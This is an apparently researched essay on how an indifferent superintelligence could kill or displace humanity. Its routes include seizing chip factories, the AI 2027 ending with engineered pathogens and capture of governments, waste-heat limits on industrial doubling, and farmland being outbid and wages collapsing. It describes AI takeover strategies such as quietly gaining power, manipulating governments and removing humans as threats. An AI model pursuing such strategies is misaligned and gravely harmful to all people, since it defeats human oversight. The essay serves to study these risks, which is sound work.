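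An AI could also stop people from building a rival without killing them directly. One commenter on the essay suggests that it could destroy their technology. Human biology has barely changed in 200,000 years, the commenter argues, and eight billion people living like cavemen wouldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. The commenter admits that most of them would starve without modern supply chains. It might be enough for the AI to seize the factories that make the most advanced computer chips. There are only a few, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all the machines they use to print those chips. The AI would still have to find the chips people already owned, but it could leave farms and hospitals alone.

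Another commenter thinks a superintelligence would have more to fear from successors it built itself than from AIs built by people, because it would be much better at building them. Someone replied that it could face both threats. The commenter answered that human-built AIs would matter only if progress slowed soon after superintelligence, so that the first superintelligence couldn't get far ahead.

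This makes Soares's position a little awkward, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly, and an AI with such a lead would have the least reason to worry about what people built next. The threat argument is stronger in the slower, more contested future that Christiano expects. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research makes this point and says that killing people to make a takeover easier is by far the most likely path to extinction. An AI only slightly more capable than all of humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and competing AIs. Once it had enough robots to manage without human workers, releasing a deadly virus would simplify the rest of its plan.

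Greenblatt answers that human coups kill surprisingly few people, and that keeping them bloodless is often the best strategy. Others objected that a coup leader wants people to rule over, while an AI wouldn't need them. This is a real difference, but it doesn't affect Greenblatt's other argument, that an AI quietly gaining power takes a risk by attacking, because a failed or partial attack would provoke a much stronger response. He also questions whether killing 90 percent of people would improve its chances much more than killing 30 percent. Leaving aside futures in which industrial expansion kills everyone, he expects takeover itself to kill about a quarter of people on average, but only rarely everyone.

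### How people die in AI 2027

The most detailed story of removal is the "race" ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote as their best guess about how superhuman AI might arrive. Everyone dies in that ending, while people keep control in the alternative "slowdown" ending. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) calls the race ending the only realistic one.

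The year in the title was the team's single most likely date, and their median estimates were somewhat later. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if a recent estimate by the evaluation group METR is right, AI is now speeding up AI research as much as it does in the story five months from now. This is evidence about the pace of research, not about whether the story gets the killing right.

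In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds Agent-4, an AI that cares about people's wishes roughly as much as most people care about insects' wishes. Agent-4 designs a successor whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4, which includes gathering resources and eliminating potential threats. In 2029 this successor and its Chinese counterpart agree on a joint replacement, Consensus-1, which has no rival.

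Industry run by these AIs begins in special economic zones in 2028. By the end of that year it produces a million robots a month, and on its own it would double in about a year. The zones are overcrowded by late 2029, so governments open more. By early 2030 the machines have filled all of them and large parts of the ocean, and they are multiplying too fast to avoid pollution. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into the areas people still control, because trillions of dollars are at stake and it has captured governments and the media.

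For about three months, the AI builds around people, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides that they are "too much of an impediment". It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently until almost everyone is infected, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

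So the AIs kill people deliberately, but they do it to take their habitat. By then people are hardly a threat. Everyone has known for months that the AIs could overpower them, and most people wouldn't resist anyway. Greenblatt says that killing them makes almost no difference to the AI's chances of taking over. But once an industry has filled its land, it needs roughly twice as much land to double in size, unless it packs its machines more tightly, and the only land left is the land people are using.

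Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for study or revival, so, as the AI Futures Project jokes in a footnote, "arguably" only a few people died. The AI doesn't use the bodies as raw material. The Project adds in another footnote that if the Earth were special to Agent-4, the AI could preserve it and mine Mercury and the asteroids instead. Consensus-1 therefore didn't physically need to kill people. It could have left them some land and grown elsewhere, but given its goals, it had too little reason to.

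The story doesn't explain exactly how people were in the way. Cities and towns cover only a few percent of the world's land, and their inhabitants had agreed to the expansion. People were presumably an obstacle because of everything else they needed, such as farmland and breathable air. If the AI had taken those slowly, billions of hungry people would have been living among its factories.

The AI Futures Project also gives a shorter version of the ending, with a different order of events. The AI kills everyone as soon as it has enough robots, and most of the industrialization seems to come afterwards. People die once the AI no longer needs their labour, when their habitat may still be largely intact.

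Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doubts that the killing would work. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he calls it far from a "slam-dunk" and objects that only one side in the story has the powers of advanced AI. The story does seem inconsistent here, since its medicine can cure most diseases by 2029 but does nothing against a dozen engineered ones a year later.

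Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, answered in the discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that such a defence needs AIs that are loyal to people. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make one, except perhaps a few academics or small companies that learn too late to matter. His answer also applies to medicine, because the AIs that plan the attack are the ones developing the cures. Buterin's objection is stronger if people have some AIs they can trust.

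### Whether people would fight for their habitat

John Clark Levin, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2026 that people would fight, and that habitat destruction would therefore rarely kill them as a side effect. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, most people don't fight.

Levin argues that people would die passively only if the AI stripped them of all power almost at once. The AI would also have to care about them enough to take over without killing them, which is probably harder, but not enough to mind killing billions afterwards. If people still had some power when they saw that the oceans were going to boil away, they would resist desperately. They might defeat the AI before it became too strong, or it might exterminate them to end the threat.

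He adds other reasons to expect that an AI would kill either few people or nearly everyone. Societies can absorb a lot of damage while their hospitals, armies and power grids still work, but deaths rise steeply once those fail. Few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would lead it to kill about half of humanity, much as few airliner accidents kill about half the people on board. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone.

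Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate as carefully as Greenblatt assumes. When current AIs defy people, he writes, they are usually hallucinating or have slipped into a psychotic or malicious persona. A more powerful AI in a similar state might set out to kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so, and then it wouldn't matter how little it would give up by sparing them.

Levin estimates a 29 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction of people in something like a zoo. He gives an 8 percent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent. These figures seem to include futures in which no AI takes over. Greenblatt assumes that an AI has taken over, and estimates that about half of people would die, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. Levin says his own numbers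 imply that about 89 percent of people would die in a takeover, which is the figure to compare with Greenblatt's half.

That doesn't obviously follow, since he never says how likely a takeover is. It does follow if the first two outcomes are always takeovers, the third never is, and half of humanity dies on average in the middle case:

$$\frac{29 \times 1 + 8 \times 0.5}{29 + 8} = \frac{33}{37} \approx 0.89$$

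On this reading, 78 percent of takeovers end in extinction or near-extinction, about three times Greenblatt's figure for extinction. But the reading also implies that no takeover leaves more than 99 percent of people alive, which Greenblatt thinks could easily happen. If 10 of Levin's 63 points were takeovers with almost no deaths, the expected share of people killed would fall from 89 to 70 percent.

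Levin is surely right that people wouldn't starve quietly if they could stop it. It is less clear that they still could, because taking over without violence isn't necessarily harder than taking over by force. In *AI 2027* the AI gains power by giving good advice and winning over governments, since open revolt would be riskier. People end up alive but powerless, even though the AI never cared about them. People might also react late. They have responded to the warming caused by their own factories mostly with treaties and lawsuits, and many would defend a machine industry that was making them rich.

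The comparison with airliners is the weakest part of the argument. Everyone on an airliner is in the same cabin, while people live on every continent, and disasters that spread across continents often kill only a fraction of the population. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans. After 1492 the population of the Americas fell by perhaps nine-tenths, mostly from disease. The survivors fought settlers for centuries and lost most of their land, but the settlers didn't exterminate them all. This shows that a powerful group can kill most of the people in its way and then live beside the rest, but it gives little reason for hope, because an indifferent optimizer would lack the settlers' scruples and would be much stronger.

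If Levin is right, many of the deaths people expect from habitat destruction would instead be deliberate killings. Habitat would still matter, because competition for land and air would cause the conflict. In his notes, Greenblatt counts killing people who "mildly get in the way" as part of industrial expansion, so some of the 15 percent chance of extinction he assigns to expansion is a chance of deliberate removal.

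### What an AI would have to know about people

Removing people also differs from the raw-material and habitat routes in how much the AI must understand. The comparison below is an inference from how each outcome would happen.

| Outcome | What the AI must recognize | Possible for an AI that knows nothing about people? |
|---|---|---|
| It uses bodies as raw material | Matter that contains useful elements or energy | Yes |
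| It takes people's habitat | Land, water or sunlight it can use | Yes |
| It spoils people's habitat | Nothing | Yes |
| It removes people as a threat | Beings that make plans and could build a rival | No |
| It spares people on purpose | Beings worth sparing, and what they need to live | No |

An AI that knew nothing about people would have no motive to remove them, and it couldn't carry out the ending of *AI 2027*, which depends on lobbying governments and knowing where people gather. But it would also lack the slight concern for people that Christiano and Greenblatt rely on, and it couldn't expect aliens to reward it for keeping people alive.

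One commenter on Soares's essay describes a kind of concern for others that seems to need less knowledge. An AI shaped by human culture might respect the boundaries of any creature whose interests matter morally. It would leave people alone because they were already there, and would do the same for a planet of octopus people. It wouldn't need to care about humans in particular, but it would still have to notice that such creatures were there.

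The claim about removal is less secure. If people sabotaged an AI's solar panels, the AI would detect the losses even if it knew nothing about people, and it might clear away whatever was near the broken panels. White blood cells kill bacteria without knowing what bacteria are. Resistance could similarly lead an AI to kill people as an unexplained disturbance, even if it never thought of them as opponents.

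This kind of removal would be cruder, though, because the AI could respond only after something had broken, and mostly where it broke. It would have no reason to attack a laboratory on another continent where people were quietly building a rival AI. People who kept away from its machines would be fairly safe until it wanted their land. Those who fought it could exploit its ignorance by making sabotage look like storm damage.

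Its ignorance probably wouldn't last. An AI that kept losing equipment to sabotage would do better if it could predict the losses, and the best way to do that is to understand the saboteurs. The more damage people did, the more reason it would have to learn that they make plans and could build things. That knowledge would give almost any AI a motive to remove them, but only an AI with some tendency to care about such creatures would become concerned for them. Soares expects an AI to be able to work out what people value by reading about them and watching them, and thinks the hard part is making it care.

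## How much industry Earth can hold before heat and air become deadly

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, so an AI could make Earth too hot for people just by running enough machines on it, whether or not it knew people existed. People who disagree about an AI's motives can still agree on how many machines that would take, because the answer depends on physics.

By this calculation, Earth could hold roughly a thousand times today's industry, or ten doublings, before heat and air became deadly. People still disagree about how long a doubling would take, where the energy would come from, and whether an AI would stop earlier for its own reasons.

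### How waste heat warms a planet

The Earth absorbs about $1.22 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. If machines add heat, the surface warms until the Earth radiates that heat away too. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, measured from absolute zero, so extra heat equal to 1 percent of the absorbed sunlight raises the temperature by a quarter of a percent. With an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C), that is a rise of about 0.7 degrees.

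Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this balance to estimate how long a civilization on any Earth-like planet could keep growing. Their formula amounts to

$$\frac{\Delta T}{T_0} = \left(1 + \frac{Q}{F}\right)^{1/4} - 1$$

where $\Delta T$ is the warming, $T_0$ the starting temperature, $Q$ the waste heat and $F$ the absorbed sunlight. The world now uses about $2 \times 10^{13}$ watts, which Balbi and Lingam spread over the planet as 0.04 watts per square metre. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly seventy times as much, so waste heat hardly matters yet.

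| Doublings from today | Energy use (watts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming from heat alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 \times 10^{13}$ | 0.016% | 0.01°C |
| 7 | $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ | 2% | 1.5°C |
| 8 | $5.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 4% | 3°C |
| 9 | $1.0 \times 10^{16}$ | 8% | 6°C |
| 10 | $2.0 \times 10^{16}$ | 17% | 11°C |
| 11 | $4.1 \times 10^{16}$ | 34% | 22°C |
| 12 | $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ | 67% | 39°C |
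| 13 | $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ | 134% | 68°C |

The warming roughly doubles each time industry doubles. People would barely notice the warming during the first six doublings, but three doublings raise it from 1.5 degrees to 11.

The formula is crude. Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe in 2100. The formula gave 0.36 degrees of warming, and the simulations gave between 0.44 and 0.54. Balbi and Lingam expect the formula's estimates to be too low in general, because it leaves out feedbacks that add to warming, such as warmer air holding more water vapour. The gap may be large, since doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, for which the formula gives 1.1 degrees of warming, but climate scientists' best estimate is about 3.

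The ocean, by contrast, slows the warming because it takes time to heat. If industry doubled every year, the top layer of the ocean would absorb enough heat to hold average warming to about half of what the formula gives, even with the extra water vapour. This would delay the same warming by about one doubling, or one year. If industry doubled every month, the delay would be about four doublings, or four months. But land heats faster than water, and most of the machines would probably be on land.

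The formula fails at high temperatures. Air full of water vapour blocks so much of the surface's radiation that a planet with warm oceans can shed only around 300 watts per square metre, however hot the surface gets. The Earth already sheds about 240. If industry doubled ten or eleven times, it would add 60 more, which could start warming that would continue even if industry stopped growing.

### How much heat people can stand

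People cool themselves by sweating, which works only if the sweat can evaporate. The usual measure of this is the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing past it. Human skin is about 35°C. When the wet-bulb temperature reaches that level, sweat no longer carries heat away, and a person dies after about six hours, according to Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*. Shade, rest and drinking water don't help. Experiments at Pennsylvania State University suggest that in humid air even healthy young adults begin to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C.

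Balbi and Lingam pick out three levels of average warming. One model of how species depend on each other predicts that ecosystems collapse worldwide at about 6 degrees. At 12 degrees, heat stress makes large parts of the Earth unlivable for people and most other mammals. At 42 degrees, the planet begins losing its water to space. By the formula, warming reaches these levels after about nine, ten and twelve doublings.

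Twelve degrees of average warming wouldn't kill everyone directly. Some people could live near the poles, and others in air-conditioned buildings while they had electricity. But one more doubling would bring the warming to more than 20 degrees, and the last refuges would stay habitable only until that doubling was complete.

### How long ten doublings would take

Energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year during the industrial era, doubling every 35 years. At that rate, ten doublings take 350 years. Automated industry could grow much faster because it could build its own workers.

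The most detailed estimates come from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder starts from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that robots and computers do all the work and that the economy reinvests all its output, then calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together. With 2017 production methods, output would double about once a year.

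The result doesn't depend much on cheap robots. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder raises the cost of robots and computing tenfold, and output still doubles in just over two years with factories running at their current rate. Worse ores make little difference because mining is a small part of the economy. Construction delays matter more, because a factory that takes two years to build ties up materials that could have more than doubled in that time. Even with these delays, the doubling time stays well under two years. Binder notes that a doubling time of about a year agrees with other estimates for full automation, including one that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar made for the research group Forethought in 2025.

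The first doublings would be slower because today's economy has few robots and makes too many consumer goods. Binder expects electricity generation to take four years to double and another two to double again. If the remaining eight doublings took a year each, industry would reach the deadly level after fourteen years. Without fossil fuels, he expects each of those eight to take closer to two years, for a total of about twenty-two years.

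Some estimates are far shorter. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for industry that doubles every week. They expect growth to speed up in stages, first with people working under an AI's direction, then with machines that copy themselves, and finally with factories that place individual atoms. Ten doublings at that rate would take ten weeks, which is less time than the sea takes to warm.

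Actual production is still growing slowly by comparison. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output doubles about every three years, averaged across types. Humanoid robot output doubles every six months, but from a base of only about 16,000 in 2025, and a shortage of precision gears would currently limit it to about 500,000 a year, five doublings above the 2025 level.

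Two readers objected to Binder's calculations. One expected advanced computer chips to be the bottleneck because their supply chain is so complex. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, though he hadn't studied them in detail. The other asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. A third reader compared this to building automatic factories on an alien planet, where the factories can keep doubling whether or not the native animals want the products. The comparison suits an indifferent optimizer, because its own goal supplies all the demand. The objection is stronger if people remain in charge.

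All these figures are rates that industry could reach, not forecasts that it will. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Fin Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder, makes this point and adds that we can learn very little from Binder's work about how likely such growth is. The doubling times range from a week to three years, so ten doublings could take anywhere from ten weeks to thirty years. The number of doublings is much less uncertain than their length, because even if the estimate of how much industry would be deadly were wrong by a factor of four, the number would change by only two.

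Naudé, an economist, calculates that if a superintelligence raised economic growth to 35 percent a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100°C after about 26 years. He assumes that energy use would grow at 31.5 percent a year, but mistakenly divides by 35 in his calculation. Using the correct rate gives 30 years. On the same assumptions, average warming would pass 12 degrees after 22 or 23 years, and Naudé agrees that the heat would kill people long before the surface reached 100°C.

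An AI might also get more done with less energy. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) treats waste heat as strictly proportional to the scale and speed of computing, which holds only if chips' efficiency stays the same. If chips became a thousand times more efficient, an AI could double its computing ten times without producing more heat. Naudé replies that efficiency has a limit, since erasing one bit of information at room temperature must release at least about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules. Today's chips release far more than that. The more serious problem is that an AI with an unlimited use for computing would probably use any efficiency gains to compute more, and the heat would keep growing.

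### Where the energy comes from

Ten doublings of energy use are deadly only if the energy is new to the Earth's surface. Coal, uranium and power beamed down from space all add heat that wouldn't otherwise be there. Sunlight that falls on the ground mostly turns into heat anyway, so a solar panel adds only the heat from light the ground would have reflected.

Balbi and Lingam calculate that solar power adds at most 30 percent as much heat as other sources for the same energy. By their formula, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by 27 degrees. That is probably much too high, because clouds and air reflect most of the sunlight that Earth sends back to space, and panels on the ground wouldn't change them. The surface reflects only about 23 watts per square metre, and absorbing all of that would cause closer to 7 degrees of warming.

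Solar panels would run out of room first. At 20 percent efficiency, panels on every square metre of land would supply about 300 times the energy people use now, or eight doublings. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could reach at most about 3,000 times the energy the economy captures today, or between eleven and twelve doublings. That would take well over half the sunlight that reaches the land and sea. People would lose their farmland to the panels well before the heat killed them.

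Sunlight is also the energy source that an AI could probably expand fastest. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder designs a solar panel that can be copied quickly. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, and it needs to last only a year. Robots unroll it on the ground and pin it down with steel staples. Counting the factories, power lines and batteries, he estimates that such an energy supply could double in ten days to a month. He doubts nuclear power could grow as fast, because large power stations take too long to build.

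Naudé cites an estimate that burning all fossil fuels would release at least 5 trillion tonnes of carbon and warm the Earth by 4 to 10 degrees. An industry that ran only on fossil fuels and doubled every year would burn them all in about eight doublings. Its waste heat would then warm the Earth by at most 3 degrees, and its carbon dioxide would do more harm over the following decades.

An AI could therefore produce deadly waste heat only by building a great deal of nuclear power on Earth or bringing energy down from space. Nuclear fuel wouldn't be the limit, because the uranium dissolved in seawater could run an industry a thousand times today's for about 500 years if reactors used all of it, not just the rare isotope that most burn now. But solar panels would be quicker to build, so an AI would need a reason to choose reactors, most likely that it had already used up the good land.

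### Boiling the oceans

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, If Anyone Builds It, describes the Earth as having vast oceans "waiting to be heated up and boiled off as coolant for computation". The image vividly illustrates that an AI has uses for things people need, but everyone would be dead long before the oceans literally boiled off.

The oceans weigh about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ kilograms, and most of the water is only a few degrees above freezing. Heating a kilogram of it to 100°C takes about 0.4 million joules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.3 million. Boiling away all the oceans would take nearly $4 \times 10^{27}$ joules, as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun in a thousand years. Warming all the air by ten degrees takes about one eighty-thousandth as much.

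Today's industry would need more than 6 million years to supply the energy needed to boil the oceans, even if no heat escaped to space. If industry doubled every year, it would supply enough in about 22 years, so the oceans would boil away roughly twelve years after the heat had become deadly. By then industry would be using 500 times as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Fusion could in principle provide that much energy, since the heavy hydrogen in seawater holds about 4,000 times what is needed to boil the oceans.

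Naudé's date for boiling oceans is actually the date when Earth's surface would reach 100°C. Most of the energy needed to boil the oceans away goes into turning the hot water into steam. If the industry in his calculation stopped growing at that date, it would need about 460 more years to supply that energy, even if no heat escaped to space.

Evaporating seawater could cool a single data centre, but not the planet. The vapour releases its heat into the air when it condenses into rain, and the Earth still has to radiate that heat into space. Industry a thousand times larger than today's, if cooled this way, would evaporate about half as much water as the Sun does now. The air would become more humid, so sweating would stop cooling people at lower temperatures than it does today. An AI could therefore kill people by using the sea as coolant, even if nearly all the water stayed in it.

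### Using up the oxygen

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines people asking a future AI to make the oceans less acidic. The AI develops a catalyst for a reaction between the sea and the air. The reaction restores the oceans but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people slowly suffocate. Russell compares such mistakes to that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. In a Future of Life Institute article, he describes a robot that "has some objective and pursues it brilliantly to the destruction of mankind".

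The example illustrates a badly chosen goal, but its numbers don't work. If the air lost a quarter of its oxygen, people at sea level would get about as much in each breath as they now would at 2,400 metres, slightly higher than Mexico City. Most of them would be fine. Tens of thousands of people live in the Peruvian mining town of La Rinconada, at about 5,100 metres, with little more than half the oxygen available at sea level, though they are not in good health. The loss would be most dangerous for people who live high in the mountains.

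Neutralizing the sea's added acidity wouldn't take nearly that much oxygen either. The sea has become more acidic because it has absorbed about 180 billion tonnes of carbon from human emissions. An AI could neutralize the added acidity without using any oxygen, by adding crushed limestone or another alkali. A method that does consume oxygen, such as letting magnesium metal corrode in the water, would use about one ten-thousandth of the oxygen in the air.

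It would also be hard for ordinary industry to use up the oxygen in the air. The atmosphere holds about $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ kilograms of oxygen. Burning every living thing on Earth would use roughly 0.1 percent of that, and burning 5 trillion tonnes of fossil carbon would use between 1 and 2 percent.

Rusting steel would lower the air's oxygen overall only if the iron was smelted with coal. Most iron ore is already a kind of rust, so a steel beam that corrodes takes back only the oxygen that the smelter removed from the ore. If the smelter used coal, that oxygen has gone into carbon dioxide instead of back into the air. Turning a quarter of the oxygen into rust would take about $7 \times 10^{17}$ kilograms of iron, or some 370,000 years of the world's present steel output. An industry that doubled every year could make that much in about eighteen years, but to smelt it with coal, an AI would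 need more than twenty times as much carbon as all the fossil fuels in Naudé's estimate.

Carbon dioxide would poison people directly at about 4 percent of the air, roughly a hundred times the present level. Fossil fuels can't supply that much, but limestone can, and heating limestone to make cement releases carbon dioxide. If the cement industry doubled every year, it would take about seventeen years to bring the air to 4 percent, and heat would kill people long before then.

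A catalyst that turned air and water into nitric acid could make Russell's story much more plausible. In a 1923 textbook, the chemists Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall pointed out that nitrogen, oxygen and water would form dilute nitric acid if anything made the reaction fast enough. This could use up most of the oxygen in the air, and it wouldn't take a large industry, because the reaction releases energy. Nobody knows of a substance that does this at ordinary temperatures, and it would make the sea far more acidic, when Russell's AI was asked to make it less so. Still, an AI that found the right chemistry and had no reason to avoid using it could make the air deadly before eighteen doublings.

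### Whether an AI would keep the Earth cool for its own machines

Machines also work better when they are cool, so an AI might limit the heat for its own sake. The best possible efficiency of a power station is

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{T_C}{T_H}$$

where $T_H$ is the temperature of its steam and $T_C$ that of its surroundings, both in kelvin. With steam at 550°C, surroundings at 15°C allow 65 percent. If the surroundings warm by 12 degrees, the limit falls to 63.5 percent, so the station loses about a fiftieth of its output. Solar panels would lose around a twentieth, and the minimum energy for erasing a bit would rise by 4 percent.

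Those losses are small compared with the gain from doubling the whole industry. An AI that considered only its own output would keep expanding well past the point where much of the land became deadly to people. It would have a stronger reason to stop if the oceans were about to start evaporating without limit, because a steam-filled atmosphere would be bad for machines too. That danger begins after ten or eleven doublings, very close to the human limit. People might survive near the poles if the AI was cautious about runaway evaporation, but they would have no safety margin.

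An AI could also shade the Earth. To cancel the heat from ten doublings, it would have to block about 17 percent of the sunlight, with screens in space covering at least 22 million square kilometres, nearly the area of North America. Crops would still grow, but each further doubling would need twice as much shade. Between the twelfth and thirteenth doublings, the waste heat would equal all the sunlight the Earth now absorbs, and the AI would have to block all sunlight to keep the Earth at its current temperature. A filter that stopped only infrared light, about half of the Sun's energy, would let plants keep growing but would reach its limit one doubling earlier.

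So shade allows two or three more doublings at most, which would take two or three years at one doubling a year. After that, the heat that would kill people would eventually stop the machines too, and an AI would have to put its industry somewhere else to keep growing. Forethought estimates that solar power in space could supply a billion times as much energy as solar power on Earth, enough for about thirty more doublings.

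People's survival then depends on when the AI stops building on Earth and starts building in space. If it switched after eight doublings, waste heat would warm the planet by about 3 degrees, which would be dangerous but would not kill everyone. If it switched after twelve, it could start in space with sixteen times as much industry. At one doubling a year, that is a four-year lead, which an indifferent optimizer would have no reason to give up.

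## Whether machines would crowd people out of land, food, water and electricity

Industry would have to double about ten times before its waste heat became deadly, but people could starve much sooner. Crops and solar panels both need sunny land, and the owners of a fast-growing machine industry might outbid farmers for it.

### Two stories in which the economy stops feeding people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines a future in which no single AI is in charge. The scenario begins with software that helps managers run companies. Companies that rely on it do better than their competitors, so the competitors adopt it too, and within a few years many companies have no human staff. Automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade mostly with each other, in a network that Critch calls the production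 web. Each firm tries, roughly, to produce as much as it can.

People do well at first because the firms sell them goods very cheaply. The low prices also make it hard to bring an antitrust case against the firms, since antitrust law mainly concerns harm to consumers. By the time people are sure that the firms' goals threaten their survival, they depend on the firms' facilities for their basic needs and can't shut them down. The farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need gradually run out, because the machines don't need them.

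Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand better records, but the firms move to countries with looser rules. Everyone still dies, because competition keeps rewarding whoever produces fastest, and correcting one company or one AI doesn't change that.

In a fast version, software agents spend the first year providing free houses and robot-run farms, which pleases almost everyone. The agents then cover the Earth with factories that each build five more every day. If each factory took up a square kilometre, a single factory and its descendants would cover all the world's land in under two weeks. Critch allows some months for this, which would still require much faster growth than Binder's estimate that automated industry would double in about a year.

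The endings of these accounts are their weakest part. Oxygen is unlikely to run out, because the air holds far more than ordinary industry could use. Critch explains why the firms no longer need to keep people happy, but he doesn't explain what happens to any particular field.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) tell a more specific story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They call it unintentional omnicide, meaning that everyone or almost everyone dies although nobody set out to kill them. Robots gain legal rights, join the workforce in 2030 and become the main producers and buyers of goods. In region after region, farming becomes less profitable than covering the fields with solar panels and other equipment for machines. People protest, but they have little money and few votes. Some turn violent, and the machines kill them as pests, which is deliberate removal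 on a small scale. Most of the others starve within a few years after the world gives up farming.

In some places, solar companies already outbid farmers for land. In the United States they commonly offer around $2,500 a year per hectare, about six times what cropland rents for. Panels have still taken well under 1 percent of American farmland, because demand for electricity is limited. If many fields disappeared, food would become more expensive and farming would pay better, which would protect the remaining fields as long as people could afford the higher prices.

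### Why a day's pay could rent less and less land

Most people buy food with their wages, so whether they could still afford it would depend largely on what human work was worth. The economics writer Noah Smith is fairly hopeful. His essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, published on Noahpinion in 2024 and reposted in 2026, applies the law of comparative advantage to jobs. Even if AI were better at everything, people might still find well-paid work as doctors, for example, if computing power were more profitable to use in engineering than in medicine.

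This works only if something limits computing power without limiting people, such as the high cost of chip factories. If the AI's owners can turn more energy and land into computing, they are competing for things people need to live. Smith compares this to the horses that cars replaced, whose stables stood on valuable city land. In his introduction to the repost, he says AI taking land and energy is a greater economic danger than AI taking jobs, and he favours legal limits on data centres.

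Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the pessimistic case with a standard model of an economy. Output $Y$ depends on labour $L$, capital $K$ (machines and buildings) and land $W$:

$$Y = A\,L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a + b + c = 1$$

$A$ is the level of technology. An AI that can do any job counts as labour, so investors can add labour and capital as fast as they can build them, but they can't add land. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, and a hectare rents for what one more hectare would add.

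If labour and capital both grow $n$-fold, wages are multiplied by $n^{-c}$ and land rents by $n^{1-c}$, so a day's pay rents only $1/n$ as much land. Better technology raises wages and rents by the same proportion, so it doesn't help people keep up with rents.

Suppose $c$ is 0.1 and labour and capital grow a thousandfold, with no change in technology. Wages would halve and rents would rise 500-fold. A hectare of cropland that now rents for 400 dollars a year would rent for 200,000. A hectare grows enough wheat for about 13 people, so the rent on the land needed for one person's wheat would rise from about 30 dollars a year to about 15,000, or 42 dollars a day. Half of the world's people now live on less than about nine dollars a day.

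Farming under lamps would limit how expensive food could get. At ten kilowatts per person and four cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about 3,500 dollars per person a year. That is still more than most people's income, and the machines' owners would also be bidding for the electricity.

Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that within 20 years wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two in three chance that they will within 100. He thinks rapid innovation could keep wages high for many years before they fall. He also points out that low wages need not mean starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

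Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that those other sources of income would also fail. They think the economy serves people mainly because it needs them as workers and customers. About 60 percent of what the US economy produces goes to pay for labour. Without that income, people might be unable to afford food and housing in a country that looked richer than ever. Entertainment might still be almost free, since it takes little besides computing. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) mainly criticises the assumption in such accounts that AI will keep progressing without interruption. If progress stopped while people were still needed for many jobs, they would keep much of their bargaining power.

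People have starved before because others could pay more for food. Two or three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the food supply was only about 5 percent below the average of the previous five years, but that wartime spending had raised the price of rice beyond what farm labourers could afford. Some historians think the harvest was worse than he estimated. In either case, property law was still in force, and the police protected grain stores from hungry people.

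Machines also use crops today that could feed people. The United States turns about a third of its maize into fuel for cars. That maize contains enough calories for roughly 600 million people, although about a third of it returns to farms as animal feed. Governments don't always put food first, and much of the demand for ethanol exists because Congress requires fuel companies to blend it into gasoline.

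### What ownership, law and transfers could prevent

High rents would not hurt people who grew their food on their own land, however much a solar company offered for it. But more than half of the world's people live in towns and cities, and landowners might choose to sell or be forced to. Farmers near growing American cities, for example, often had to pay tax on what a developer would give for their land, and some had to sell it to pay the tax. Every state now taxes farmland according to its value for farming.

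Governments could forbid people to sell the land that feeds them. Allowing such sales has gone badly before. In 1887 the US Congress began dividing Native American reservations into private plots, which owners could generally sell after 25 years. By 1934 Native Americans had lost about two-thirds of their land, partly through such sales and partly because the government sold land it called surplus.

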